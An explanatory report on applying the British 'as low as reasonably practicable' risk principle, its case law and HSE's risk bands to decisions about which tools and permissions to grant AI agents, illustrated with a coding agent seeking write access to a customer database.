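# Applying "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) reasoning to the capabilities granted to AI agents

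## What ALARP requires, and what it means to grant an AI agent a capability

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a principle of British health and safety law. It requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next reduction would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, uses the principle to judge whether an employer has done enough.

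AI agents raise a similar question. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as a shell (a program for running commands on a computer), a browser, a database or a payment service. Somebody has to decide which tools the agent gets, what it may do with them and how long it may run before a person checks on it. Most of these permissions make the agent more useful but also give it more ways to do damage. ALARP is a worked-out method for making such decisions, but Parliament did not write it with software permissions in mind, and no legal system appears to apply it specifically to them.

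The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* uses slightly different wording. It requires every employer, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work and to protect other people whom its business may put at risk. Lawyers shorten this phrase to SFAIRP, while risk specialists prefer the term ALARP. HSE considers that both call for the same tests, although legal proceedings must use the wording of the relevant legislation. The duty falls on the "duty-holder", whom HSE defines as the person or organisation that creates the risk.

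ALARP requires a duty-holder to adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates the test with two extremes. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most real decisions lie between these extremes, and HSE concedes that there is no simple formula for making them.

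### From coal mines to nuclear power

The phrase "reasonably practicable" comes from mining law. The Coal Mines Act 1911 put absolute duties on mine owners, such as keeping the roof and sides of underground roads secure, but an owner could escape damages by showing that it was "not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach". The Attorney-General read this clause to the House of Commons in a debate recorded in Hansard (1954). In the same debate an MP, Sir Thomas Moore, repeated a judge's illustration of the idea. If a man drops a shilling into deep water, some device might bring it up again, but the labour and time involved mean that recovering it is not reasonably practicable.

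The Court of Appeal gave the phrase "reasonably practicable" its standard interpretation in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), and in 1974 Parliament made it the test for every employer's general duty.

The idea that some risks are too great to run at all, whatever the cost of reducing them, was published later and came from the nuclear industry. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public is tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, and revised it in 1992 after a public consultation and a second nuclear inquiry. Its central distinction is between "tolerable" and "acceptable" risks. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling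 it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible, whereas people who accept a risk take it pretty well as it is. HSE added that the final judgement about tolerability belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, not to experts alone. A company's customers cannot make that judgement about its AI agents if they never learn what the agents are allowed to do.

HSE still relies on this framework, but it is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors on ALARP and now sends readers to the National Archives for the old text. In a notice last updated in June 2025, HSE says the principles of the tolerability framework will not change, but it does not say the same about the guidelines. Most of the standard explanations of gross disproportion and good practice come from those guidelines, so their wording may change, though the review cannot alter the statute or the case law.

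### The order of reasoning

HSE's guidance, taken together, yields a sequence of six steps.

1. Identify the hazard. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will actually do so, together with a measure of how bad the effect would be. Duty-holders need to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.
2. Check which band the risk falls in. Some risks are so great that the duty-holder must refuse them or bring them down almost regardless of cost. Others are so small that ordinary precautions suffice. Between these lies the region that is tolerable only if the risk is ALARP. HSE marks the boundaries with annual chances of death.
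3. Apply relevant good practice, meaning the established controls that HSE accepts as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. In most everyday cases the reasoning can stop here, because the people who settled the good practice have already done the weighing.
4. Test further measures for gross disproportion. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, which dealt with major accident hazards at sites such as chemical works, this came down to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Answering the first produces a list of measures. The operator must then carry out every reasonable measure on it, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
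5. Record the decision. An employer with five or more staff must write down the hazards, who might be harmed and what it is doing about them, according to HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk*. HSE adds that the priority is to control the risks in practice and that paperwork alone will not do it. Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites have to submit a full safety report.
6. Review it. New techniques may make a further control reasonably practicable. New evidence may show that the hazard is worse than people thought, or less bad, in which case HSE accepts a relaxation as long as the risk remains ALARP.

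Steps 2 and 3 can come in either order. In the guidance for chemical sites, assessors confirmed good practice first and then put the remaining risk, the "residual risk", into a band. Checking the band first helps catch things that nobody should run at all. But a risk that looks intolerable with no controls may fall a long way once ordinary controls are in place, so a duty-holder who checks the band first needs to check it again afterwards.

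Under step 4, HSE also expects the duty-holder to choose the option with the lowest residual risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. HSE does not accept large savings alone as a reason to choose another option that passes, even if it leaves only slightly more risk.

A duty-holder can follow all six steps correctly and somebody may still be hurt, because the only way to eliminate an activity's risk entirely is to stop the activity. HSE describes as fallacies the ideas that ALARP means there will be no accidents and that inspectors can insist on every conceivable control.

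### How an agent acts, and what a grant changes

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. They called a system more "agentic" the harder its goals, the more complex its surroundings, the better it copes with the unexpected and the less supervision it needs. They were writing at OpenAI in the GPT-4 era, and thought that GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. AI systems can now do more, but the paper's description of how the parts of an agent fit together is still useful.

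A language model on its own only produces output such as text. To turn it into an agent, a deployer wraps it in a program and supplies a list of tools. When the model outputs a request, such as a database query, the program runs it through an account the deployer has set up and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task ends. The agent therefore acts on the world through its tools and the accounts behind them. If the account can only read, even a correctly written command to delete a record fails, unless the access controls have a flaw or the agent finds a password for an account with more access.

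In this report, a *capability* is a tool, permission or degree of autonomy that people grant to an agent. What the model is able to do is its *ability*, though writers on AI often call that a capability too. Neither implies the other. For example, a model may be able to write flawless database commands but have no access to a database. The distinction matters for ALARP because HSE limits the assessment to risks that the duty-holder can control or whose consequences it can mitigate. A company that rents a model has little say over the model's abilities, which come mostly from the developer's training, but it can change the agent's capabilities in minutes.

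The harm a model can do depends on the capabilities it is granted. With read-only access to a database, an agent can leak what it reads or draw wrong conclusions from it, but it can't change the records. Write access lets it corrupt or delete them, and recovery depends on backups and on how soon someone notices. Spending power lets it cause harm outside the company's own systems, which backups can't undo. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

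Letting an agent run unsupervised adds no new kind of action, but it removes a person's chance to catch a bad one, so a single mistake can be repeated across a whole table of records. In HSE's terms, write access and spending power create new hazards, while the lack of supervision mostly makes existing hazards more likely to cause harm and increases the amount of harm they cause.

Granted capabilities also interact. An agent that can read customer records and, for an unrelated purpose, send e-mail can also e-mail those records to strangers. HSE tells duty-holders to assess the full picture rather than consider hazards in isolation, and this advice applies to agents with very little adjustment.

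### A request for write access

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company's engineers use a coding agent that runs on an outside developer's model. The agent can edit the company's source code, run tests and query a copy of the customer database. It has no access to the live database, which holds the details and orders of every current customer. When a bug leaves faulty records there, an engineer has to repair them by hand. The engineers are tired of this and ask the company to give the agent write access to the live database, so that it can find the bug, fix the code and correct the records in one go.

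The capability would let the agent repair customer records, but the agent might run a sensible repair on the wrong table, or write a condition that matches every customer instead of the few with faulty records.

The company has many options besides yes and no. It could give the agent access to only certain tables, following "least privilege", the security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. It could have the agent try each repair on the copy first, or take a snapshot of the data before every change. It could also require an engineer to approve each write, though that would use up some of the time the engineers hoped to save. Under ALARP, the company would put the ordinary controls in place first, then adopt each remaining one unless its burden was grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent.

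### Where the fit is doubtful

Parliament and the courts developed ALARP for physical hazards controlled by an identifiable employer. The database request poses no physical hazard, and several parties are involved in it.

The 1974 Act covers health, safety and welfare, and HSE limits risk assessment to the matters the legislation covers. Losing customer records may ruin a company and may well breach other laws, but it does not normally injure anyone, so the Act puts no ALARP duty on the company. However, HSE holds that any use of AI with an impact on workplace health and safety requires a risk assessment and controls so far as is reasonably practicable, including against cyber security threats. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an article on a trade website, dates this position to January 2026. The position places AI within existing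 law instead of treating it as a special category. An agent with write access to the settings of a factory press would presumably fall under ALARP proper because of the danger to workers, not because of the permission itself.

The method could still apply to AI agents, because the 1974 Act sets what duty-holders must achieve and leaves them to work out how. HSE credits this approach with leaving room for new technology. HSE's risk scale is harder to apply, because the boundaries between its bands are chances of death, which don't measure harms such as a deleted customer table.

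The other difficulty is deciding who is responsible. A mine owner controlled the mine and could prop up the roof, but an agent has at least three parties behind it, which Shavit and colleagues call the model developer, the system deployer and the user. In the database case these are the outside firm that trained the model, the company that connects it to the tools, and the engineer who sets the task. The developer could have prevented the purchase of the plane ticket with a more reliable model, the deployer by requiring approval, and the user by not delegating purchases. Even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they make no firm recommendation on how to divide that accountability.

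Section 6 of the 1974 Act also puts duties on those who design, manufacture, import or supply articles for use at work, so the Act is somewhat less focused on the employer than this contrast suggests. They must test the article and pass on the information people need to use it safely. If the customer undertakes in writing to take specified safety steps, the supplier's own duty is reduced to a reasonable extent. A developer who rents out a model on condition that the deployer restricts its use is in a fairly similar position. But the section covers articles and substances, and a model running on somebody else's servers does not fit easily into either category.

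ALARP law therefore doesn't restrict how the company decides on the engineers' request. The open questions are whether the company would decide better if it used ALARP reasoning anyway, and whether a legislator could sensibly require it to.

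## How courts have interpreted "reasonably practicable"

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable", so the meaning of the phrase depends on the courts. HSE admits that there is "little guidance from the courts" on what it means to reduce a risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE takes its test of gross disproportion from one 1949 mining case. Later cases mostly concern which risks count, what a duty-holder should have known and who has to prove what.

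None of the cases involved AI agents, so they apply only by analogy, and not as law, to the engineers' request for write access to the live customer database. But the judges had to settle questions that any version of the rule for agents would also raise.

### The computation in Edwards

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a mass of material fell from the side and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay with no timber to support it, and it gave way because of a hidden defect, a slippery surface formed by a fossilised tree. The law required the mine's owner, the National Coal Board, to keep the road secure unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that the wall had looked strong, and that if it had to prop this road, it would have to prop every road in every mine, which would cost far too much.

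In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal rejected the Board's argument that propping every road in its mines would cost too much. The Board only had to prop the roads that needed it, and it had never tried to work out which those were. Lord Justice Asquith said the Board should have weighed the risk against the sacrifice, whether in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. A mine owner escapes liability if it can show a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should get.

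Edwards also affects how a duty-holder calculates cost. The Board had priced a precaution for all its mines and then used that figure to refuse it for one road. HSE now tells its inspectors to look at each location separately, because a control that costs too much across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable where the risk is high or the control is cheap. The company with the coding agent could easily make the Board's mistake by refusing to have engineers approve the agent's actions because nobody could approve all of them, when only writes to the customer tables need approval.

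Asquith said that the owner must make the computation "at a point of time anterior to the accident". This protects the owner from being judged on what it could not have known beforehand, but it leaves a duty-holder who never thought about the risk in a weak position. In the database example, the company should assess the available controls before it switches on write access. A cost estimate made after the agent has deleted a table would carry little weight.

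HSE also holds that a duty-holder's ability to pay is irrelevant, because the law should treat competitors alike. A start-up could not justify a missing backup by saying it could not afford one.

### What the duty-holder could have known

In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), part of a mine roof fell and killed a miner. The cause was an unusual geological condition called "slickenside", which nobody knew how to detect before a fall. The miner's side argued that the owner could have propped all its roofs, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable". The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this argument and found for the owner. Lord Mance later summarised its reasoning in the UK Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

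Lord Reid began in Marshall from the strict position that an owner must take any practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in the whole circumstances. He considered it unreasonable to require props in this case because the danger was very rare and the trouble and expense would have been considerable, though not prohibitive. Props would also have given nothing like complete protection, and they might have given the miners a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that a court could settle such cases by looking only at the proportion between risk and sacrifice. Within five years of Edwards, the highest court was therefore already treating the test as wider than a comparison of those two factors.

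The point about false security applies well to agents. Suppose an engineer has to approve every write, and starts approving them without reading after the first hundred requests. The step takes time and catches few mistakes, while everyone assumes somebody is checking. Under Marshall, the company could count these weaknesses against the approval step, but it would still have to consider other controls, such as a snapshot before each change.

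Austin Rover v HM Inspector of Factories (1990) dealt with misuse by other people. Contractors were cleaning a paint-spray booth at a car plant when a flash fire killed one of them. The contractor's workers had ignored safety instructions about flammable thinners. The prosecution argued that Austin Rover, which controlled the premises, should have taken its own precautions. The House of Lords found for the company because it could not reasonably have foreseen this misuse of the premises. Lord Goff explained that the likelihood of a risk has to be weighed against the means of eliminating it, including their cost.

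On this reasoning, someone who grants an agent a permission would have to guard against misuse they could expect, but not against every conceivable misuse. A repair command that matches every customer instead of a few is a familiar database accident, so the company could hardly call it unforeseeable. The company might be excused the first time a more bizarre failure happened, but probably not after other companies had published accounts of the same thing. A court might also expect more from the company than in Austin Rover, because the contractor in that case owed legal duties of its own and an agent owes none.

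The Court of Appeal also widened the duty in R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993). Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that the public had been in danger from them. The court held that "risk" in section 3 of the 1974 Act, which protects people other than employees, means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger. A duty-holder can therefore break the law before anyone comes to harm. By the same reasoning, if an agent's task doesn't require deleting records, leaving it with the right to do so would count against the company even if the agent never used that right.

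### Who has to prove it

In most criminal trials the prosecution has to prove every part of the offence. Section 40 of the 1974 Act makes an exception for duties qualified by "so far as is reasonably practicable". Once the prosecution has shown that the employer failed to ensure safety, the employer has to prove on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the prosecution's, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The House of Lords had already taken the same approach in a civil case, Nimmo v Alexander Cowan (1968), where a majority held that an employer had to plead and prove that a safer workplace was not reasonably practicable.

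A 1989 European directive makes employers responsible for their workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. Member states may relieve employers of responsibility only for events that were unforeseeable and beyond their control, or exceptional and unavoidable despite all due care. The European Commission thought that "so far as is reasonably practicable" excused British employers more often than this. In Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05, 2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge without endorsing the British wording. It held that the directive did not require employers to be liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had failed to show that the British wording gave workers less protection than the directive demanded. A legislator who used the same phrase for AI agents would be imposing a demanding but limited duty. A company that proved it had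 taken every reasonably practicable precaution would not be in breach, even if its agent still destroyed records.

R v Chargot (2008) shows how demanding the duty can be. A dumper truck overturned on a building site, killing its driver. Nobody had seen the accident, and the prosecution could not say exactly what had gone wrong. The House of Lords held that the prosecution did not have to identify the acts or omissions that put the defendants in breach. Lord Hope said that the 1974 Act describes a result that the employer must achieve. An employer that does not achieve it is in breach unless it can show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. He limited this to material risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. The Act does not cover trivial or fanciful risks, nor does it aim at an environment that is "entirely risk free".

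It is often hard to say why an AI agent issued a particular command, but under the Chargot approach the prosecution would not have to. It would have to show that the permission had created a material risk. The company would then have to prove that no further control was reasonably practicable, and would need evidence of which controls it had considered and why it had rejected some of them.

In *Baker*, however, Lord Dyson accepted that the burden of proof is likely to decide few cases of this kind. Where both sides have good evidence, the court decides which is right. The burden matters most when evidence is missing, as it often would be for a company that keeps no logs of its agent's actions.

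### Baker and the "unjustified gloss"

Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971. For 18 years its machines exposed her to about 85 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and she lost a little of her hearing. A government code of practice of 1972 had set the limit at 90 decibels, which is well above 85 because every extra three decibels doubles the sound energy. The code also warned that staying within the limit would not remove all risk, since some people have more sensitive ears than others. Mrs Baker based her claim partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep every workplace safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

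The trial judge found no breach. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. In its view, an employer who had identified any risk had to eliminate it if practicable, even if an official body had called the risk acceptable, unless the cost and difficulty substantially outweighed the risk. The Supreme Court reversed this decision by three votes to two (Matrix Legal Support Service, 2011, *New Judgment*).

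Lord Mance, for the majority, held that safety is a matter of judgement and depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. He objected that the Court of Appeal's approach would make employers deal with any more than minimal risk unless the cost was prohibitive, even where responsible employers saw no need to act. O'Leary, in *Loud & clear?*, a commentary by one of Mrs Baker's barristers, notes that the decision overruled *Larner v British Steel* (1993). In that case a structure with an undetected crack fell on a worker, and the Court of Appeal refused to ask whether the employer could have foreseen the danger. Cetnik and Keen (2011), in *Back to the future?*, thought that *Baker* might also change how courts read duties in other old statutes.

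The decision gives considerable protection to employers who follow an official code, but Lord Dyson said a code may not protect them if interested parties lobbied to lower its standards, if everyone in the field has grown apathetic about the danger, or if the code has fallen behind the science. The court also held two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, to a stricter standard because they understood by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels was damaging some workers' hearing. It restored the judge's finding that they should have acted by the start of 1985, whereas the average employer had until 1990. Lord Mance had doubts about this part because he thought the two companies had merely formed a more cautious view of the same facts.

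A company that deploys agents could end up in the same position as Courtaulds. If its own tests show that the agent sometimes writes to the wrong table, it knows more than the average deployer, and following usual industry practice would no longer be enough.

Lord Kerr, who dissented, was harsher on all the employers. An acoustic engineer had testified that his advice covered how to comply with the law and the code, but not how to avoid foreseeable harm to the workforce. Lord Kerr thought the employers should have asked how to avoid that harm, particularly as the code itself warned that some people would remain at risk. His criticism would also apply to any company that reads a security standard only to find out which requirements it must meet before an agent goes live.

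People now argue about paragraph 84 of *Baker*, where Lord Mance rejected a test that Lady Justice Smith had set out in the Court of Appeal. She had said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before other considerations could outweigh the desirability of taking precautions. He called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute requires the employer simply to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

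He was criticising the word "substantial", and the word "gross" does not appear in the paragraph. But if the statute does not allow a requirement of substantial disproportion, it is hard to see how it could allow one of gross disproportion, which is a higher threshold. Lord Kerr read Lady Justice Smith as requiring gross disproportion and agreed with her. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) presents the remark as a direct criticism of "gross disproportion". *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025), a law firm's commentary, attributes it to the court as a whole.

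Fingleton reports that some people think the remark binds later courts and others think it doesn't. Under the English system of precedent, a lower court must follow the reasoning on which a higher court's decision rests. A judge's other comments may persuade later judges but don't bind them.

Several things suggest that paragraph 84 is only a comment. The majority had decided that Mrs Baker's workplace was safe by the standards of its time, so they did not need to ask what more was reasonably practicable, and Lord Mance said that the point "does not strictly arise". Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before it but did not mention paragraph 84. Lord Saville, the remaining member of the majority, agreed in general terms with both Lord Mance and Lord Dyson. The case also did not depend on cost, because the trial judge had found that cost was no valid reason for not having a policy of voluntary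 hearing protection.

Those who want to drop the word "gross" still have a decent argument. The word comes from Asquith's judgment in Edwards, not from the statute, and in Coltness Iron v Sharp (1938) Lord Atkin had asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". The remark also comes from the country's highest court. It probably does not bind anyone, but a judge who wanted to abandon gross disproportion could cite it. The test is therefore less secure than HSE's guidance suggests in still saying that the disproportion must always be gross.

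For an agent's permissions, the dispute matters only for controls whose burden somewhat exceeds their benefit. One such control might be testing every repair on the copy of the database first. Under the Edwards test, the company would have to adopt this control, but on Lord Mance's reading it might not have to.

### Australia puts cost last

Australian courts began from the same English cases but have put less emphasis on gross disproportion. In Slivak v Lurgi (2001), a worker hurt while putting up a structure sued the company that had designed it. Justice Gaudron, in the High Court of Australia, said that "reasonably practicable" consists of ordinary words and calls for a value judgement on all the facts. She drew three propositions from the earlier cases: the phrase means something narrower than "physically possible", a court must judge by what was known at the time, and it must balance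 the likelihood of the risk against the cost, time and trouble of averting it. She did not say that the balance has to be grossly uneven. The defendant was a designer, and the nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be the model's developer.

Baiada Poultry v The Queen (2012) is more directly useful because it concerns relying on others' expertise. Baiada, a poultry company, used contractors to catch its chickens and take them for processing. A driver died while the contractors were loading crated birds with a forklift, and a jury convicted Baiada of failing to provide a safe workplace. The High Court set the conviction aside because the trial judge had not properly told the jury to consider whether engaging experienced contractors might have been all that was reasonably practicable for Baiada. The prosecution had to do more than identify a further step that Baiada might have taken and that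 might have made some difference.

A company that rents a model could likewise argue that it relied on the developer's safeguards. This argument would probably be weaker in Britain. Lord Mance noted in *Baker* that an employer's duty under the Factories Act was non-delegable, so an employer that left the work to independent contractors was still responsible for taking all reasonably practicable measures. Even in Australia, the argument would not help with controls that only the company can operate, such as the permissions on its own database.

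Section 18 of Australia's model work health and safety law, which every state and territory except Victoria has adopted in some form, defines "reasonably practicable". Duty-holders must take into account all relevant matters, including the likelihood of the risk, the degree of harm, what they know or ought to know about the risk and how to control it, and whether suitable controls are available. They must assess the risk and the available controls before considering cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk". The prosecution must prove that a further measure was reasonably practicable, whereas in Britain the defendant must prove that it was not.

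A company could easily adopt the Australian order for agents. It would first list what could go wrong with write access and which controls exist, and only then ask what the controls cost. This makes it harder to drop a control because somebody assumed at the start that it would be too much trouble.

### The attempt to rewrite the test

The cost of nuclear power made the argument over *Baker* a political question. In 2025 the British government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find out why nuclear projects were so slow and expensive. In its interim report that August, the taskforce said many stakeholders wanted a re-evaluation of how the industry applied ALARP, particularly the words "reasonably practicable".

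The final report followed in November 2025. Fingleton described the case law as inconsistent and concluded that it needed clarifying, especially as he wanted companies to make more use of cost-benefit analysis. Recommendation 8 proposed secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. It would replace gross disproportion with the question of what is proportionate. Six factors would settle this:

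- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from ministers or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity from taking place

Most of these factors are already in the case law. Lord Reid and Lord Goff weighed likelihood against cost and trouble, and Lord Dyson gave weight to official guidance. The last factor is new because it counts the benefits that people would forgo. Removing "gross" is the other important change, because it would take away the bias towards safety that HSE reads into the present test.

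Fingleton's evidence that the test itself is at fault is weaker than his evidence that the industry applies it badly. In one of his examples, inspectors challenged a Japanese reactor design because of how high it lifted spent fuel. They raised alternatives, including a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long, but accepted the original design after much delay and expense. If the alternatives were "grossly disproportionate", as Fingleton says, the existing test should have ruled them out when correctly applied. He also writes that the concept of gross disproportion is not used internationally. That may be true of nuclear regulation, but Australia's model law contains the words.

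The taskforce dealt with nuclear projects, but its recommendation concerned the meaning of the 1974 Act, which covers nearly every employer in Great Britain. Nail saw important consequences for health and safety regulation well beyond the nuclear industry.

The UK government responded more cautiously in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers could more easily tell what it means in practice. It said it would consult by summer 2026, keep the existing level of protection for workers and the public, and aim to finalise any changes before the end of the year. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website likewise referred to clarifying proportionality "in nuclear".

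Defining the term would not replace it, and the response does not specify whether the definition will follow the six factors. The definition will need careful drafting, because the response's own summary of the case law states the test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost. If the definition covers only nuclear employers, the same words in the same Act could come to mean different things at a nuclear power station and a chemical works. Anyone applying the rule to AI agents would then have to specify which version they meant.

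By early December 2026, neither the promised definition nor any public sign of the consultation had appeared. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that clarifications of "risk definitions" were more than 90 days late. This probably refers to Recommendation 6, on what level of risk is tolerable, because the government had promised that work for June. The consultation on gross disproportion was due by summer, so it would not yet have been that late.

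Other parts of the programme have moved faster. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency told ministers in September what they had changed or planned to change to speed up licensing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave 18 September as the closing date for comments and December as the expected date for the final text. Such guidance can change how inspectors apply the law, but not what an employer has to prove in court.

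*UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the government still aims to complete the whole overhaul by the end of 2027, but lists delays among the remaining concerns. The earlier deadline for gross disproportion now looks very hard to meet. Until Parliament or a court changes the test, HSE will presumably keep applying the one from Edwards, and a company that wants to try ALARP reasoning on its agents should start from that version.

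## Sorting capabilities into tolerable and intolerable risk

Under ALARP, the company with the coding agent must ask whether it may run the risk at all before it prices any control. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the regulator uses three bands and a few numbers to answer this question for dangers to life.

### The bands and their figures

Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits. The activity has to stop unless somebody can modify it to reduce the risk, or there are exceptional reasons for keeping it. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable": people generally regard them as insignificant and well controlled. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if they are ALARP, and people put up with them for the sake of jobs, cheaper goods or electricity.

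HSE mostly weighs benefits against costs in the lower two bands, but it bases the top band mainly on equity, the principle that nobody should have to bear more than a certain risk, however much others gain. For agents, this would mean that saving engineers time could not justify a permission in the top band.

HSE expresses the boundaries as a person's chance of being killed in a given year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Risks below 1 in a million are broadly acceptable for both groups. By comparison, HSE put the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, at 1 in 100 a year.

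Risks rarely exceed the upper limits, because the limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control and the risks in most industries are far lower. In 1999/2000 the annual risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, and 1 in 21,438 in construction.

A low average risk is not enough to show that a risk is acceptable either. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. An agent's average could be similarly low even if nearly all its mistakes affected a small group of customers, such as those with foreign addresses.

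These figures measure *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person dies. *Societal risk* takes into account how many people an event could kill at once. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. This threshold came from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament debated reports on the danger to local residents, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once improvements had been made. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush at a sports ground, and AI agents resemble those installations less than either of these does.

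### From one in a million to 0.02 millisieverts

Inspectors at a nuclear site can measure or calculate a dose of radiation but not a chance of death, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) converts the risk bands into doses. It calls the upper boundary the "basic safety level", and in its 2014 principles it called the lower one the "basic safety objective".

The conversion uses the linear no-threshold model, which is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose. A common rounded estimate is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. Dividing 1 in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv), which was ONR's objective for the yearly dose to anyone outside a site.

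In the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the frequency at which accidents reach the safety level, the upper boundary, depends on the dose they give somebody off the site. For doses between 0.1 and 1 mSv, this frequency is once a year. Each tenfold increase in dose cuts it by a factor of ten, down to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 mSv. The lower boundary is always a hundredth of the upper one.

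The safety level for accidents that could kill 100 or more people is once in 100,000 years. This is about ten times stricter than HSE's criterion for 50 deaths when that criterion is scaled to 100 deaths. The scaling assumes that doubling the number of deaths halves the tolerable frequency, as HSE's guidance for chemical sites does.

### Disputes over the figures

Engineers often misapply these numbers. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) listed mistakes they had come across as risk consultants. Some companies tighten an individual limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million because ten people are exposed, although each person's limit should stay the same however many others share the danger. Others compare the risk from a single accident scenario with a limit meant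 to cover every hazard a person faces, so one scenario can use up the whole allowance. If a target is too lenient, the plant lacks enough protection, while an overly strict target makes the company buy an expensive safety system it doesn't need. These mistakes don't show that HSE's figures are wrong, and the paper itself uses those figures to derive better targets for single scenarios.

Fingleton's review for the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" for disproportionate decisions, and its Recommendation 6 called on the government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. The UK government agreed that the sector's reading of the risk bands had drifted towards excessive caution. In effect, the lower boundary had become a goal for operators. It no longer marked the point where a regulator could stop scrutinising a risk, and each improvement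 became the starting point for the next request.

The government's main example is the 0.02 mSv figure. It calls this overly conservative because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, and it says the figure leads regulators to impose upgrades that have no health benefits. The comparison with average exposure shows how small the dose is, but HSE's limits for the public concern risks that somebody imposes on them, and nobody imposes most background radiation. The claim that the upgrades have no health benefits is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to keep the linear no-threshold model, under which any reduction in dose reduces risk somewhat. The government could more defensibly claim that the benefit is far too small for the money, but the gross-disproportion test can address that without a new boundary.

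Critics of the reforms question the evidence for them more generally. *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), by Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, argues that the government bases its programme on assumption, plays down safety risks, denies that there are trade-offs, and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The last criticism is about energy policy, and a reader could accept it and still think 0.02 mSv too strict. But those who want to relax a limit should have to show that it is too cautious, and a comparison with background radiation doesn't show that.

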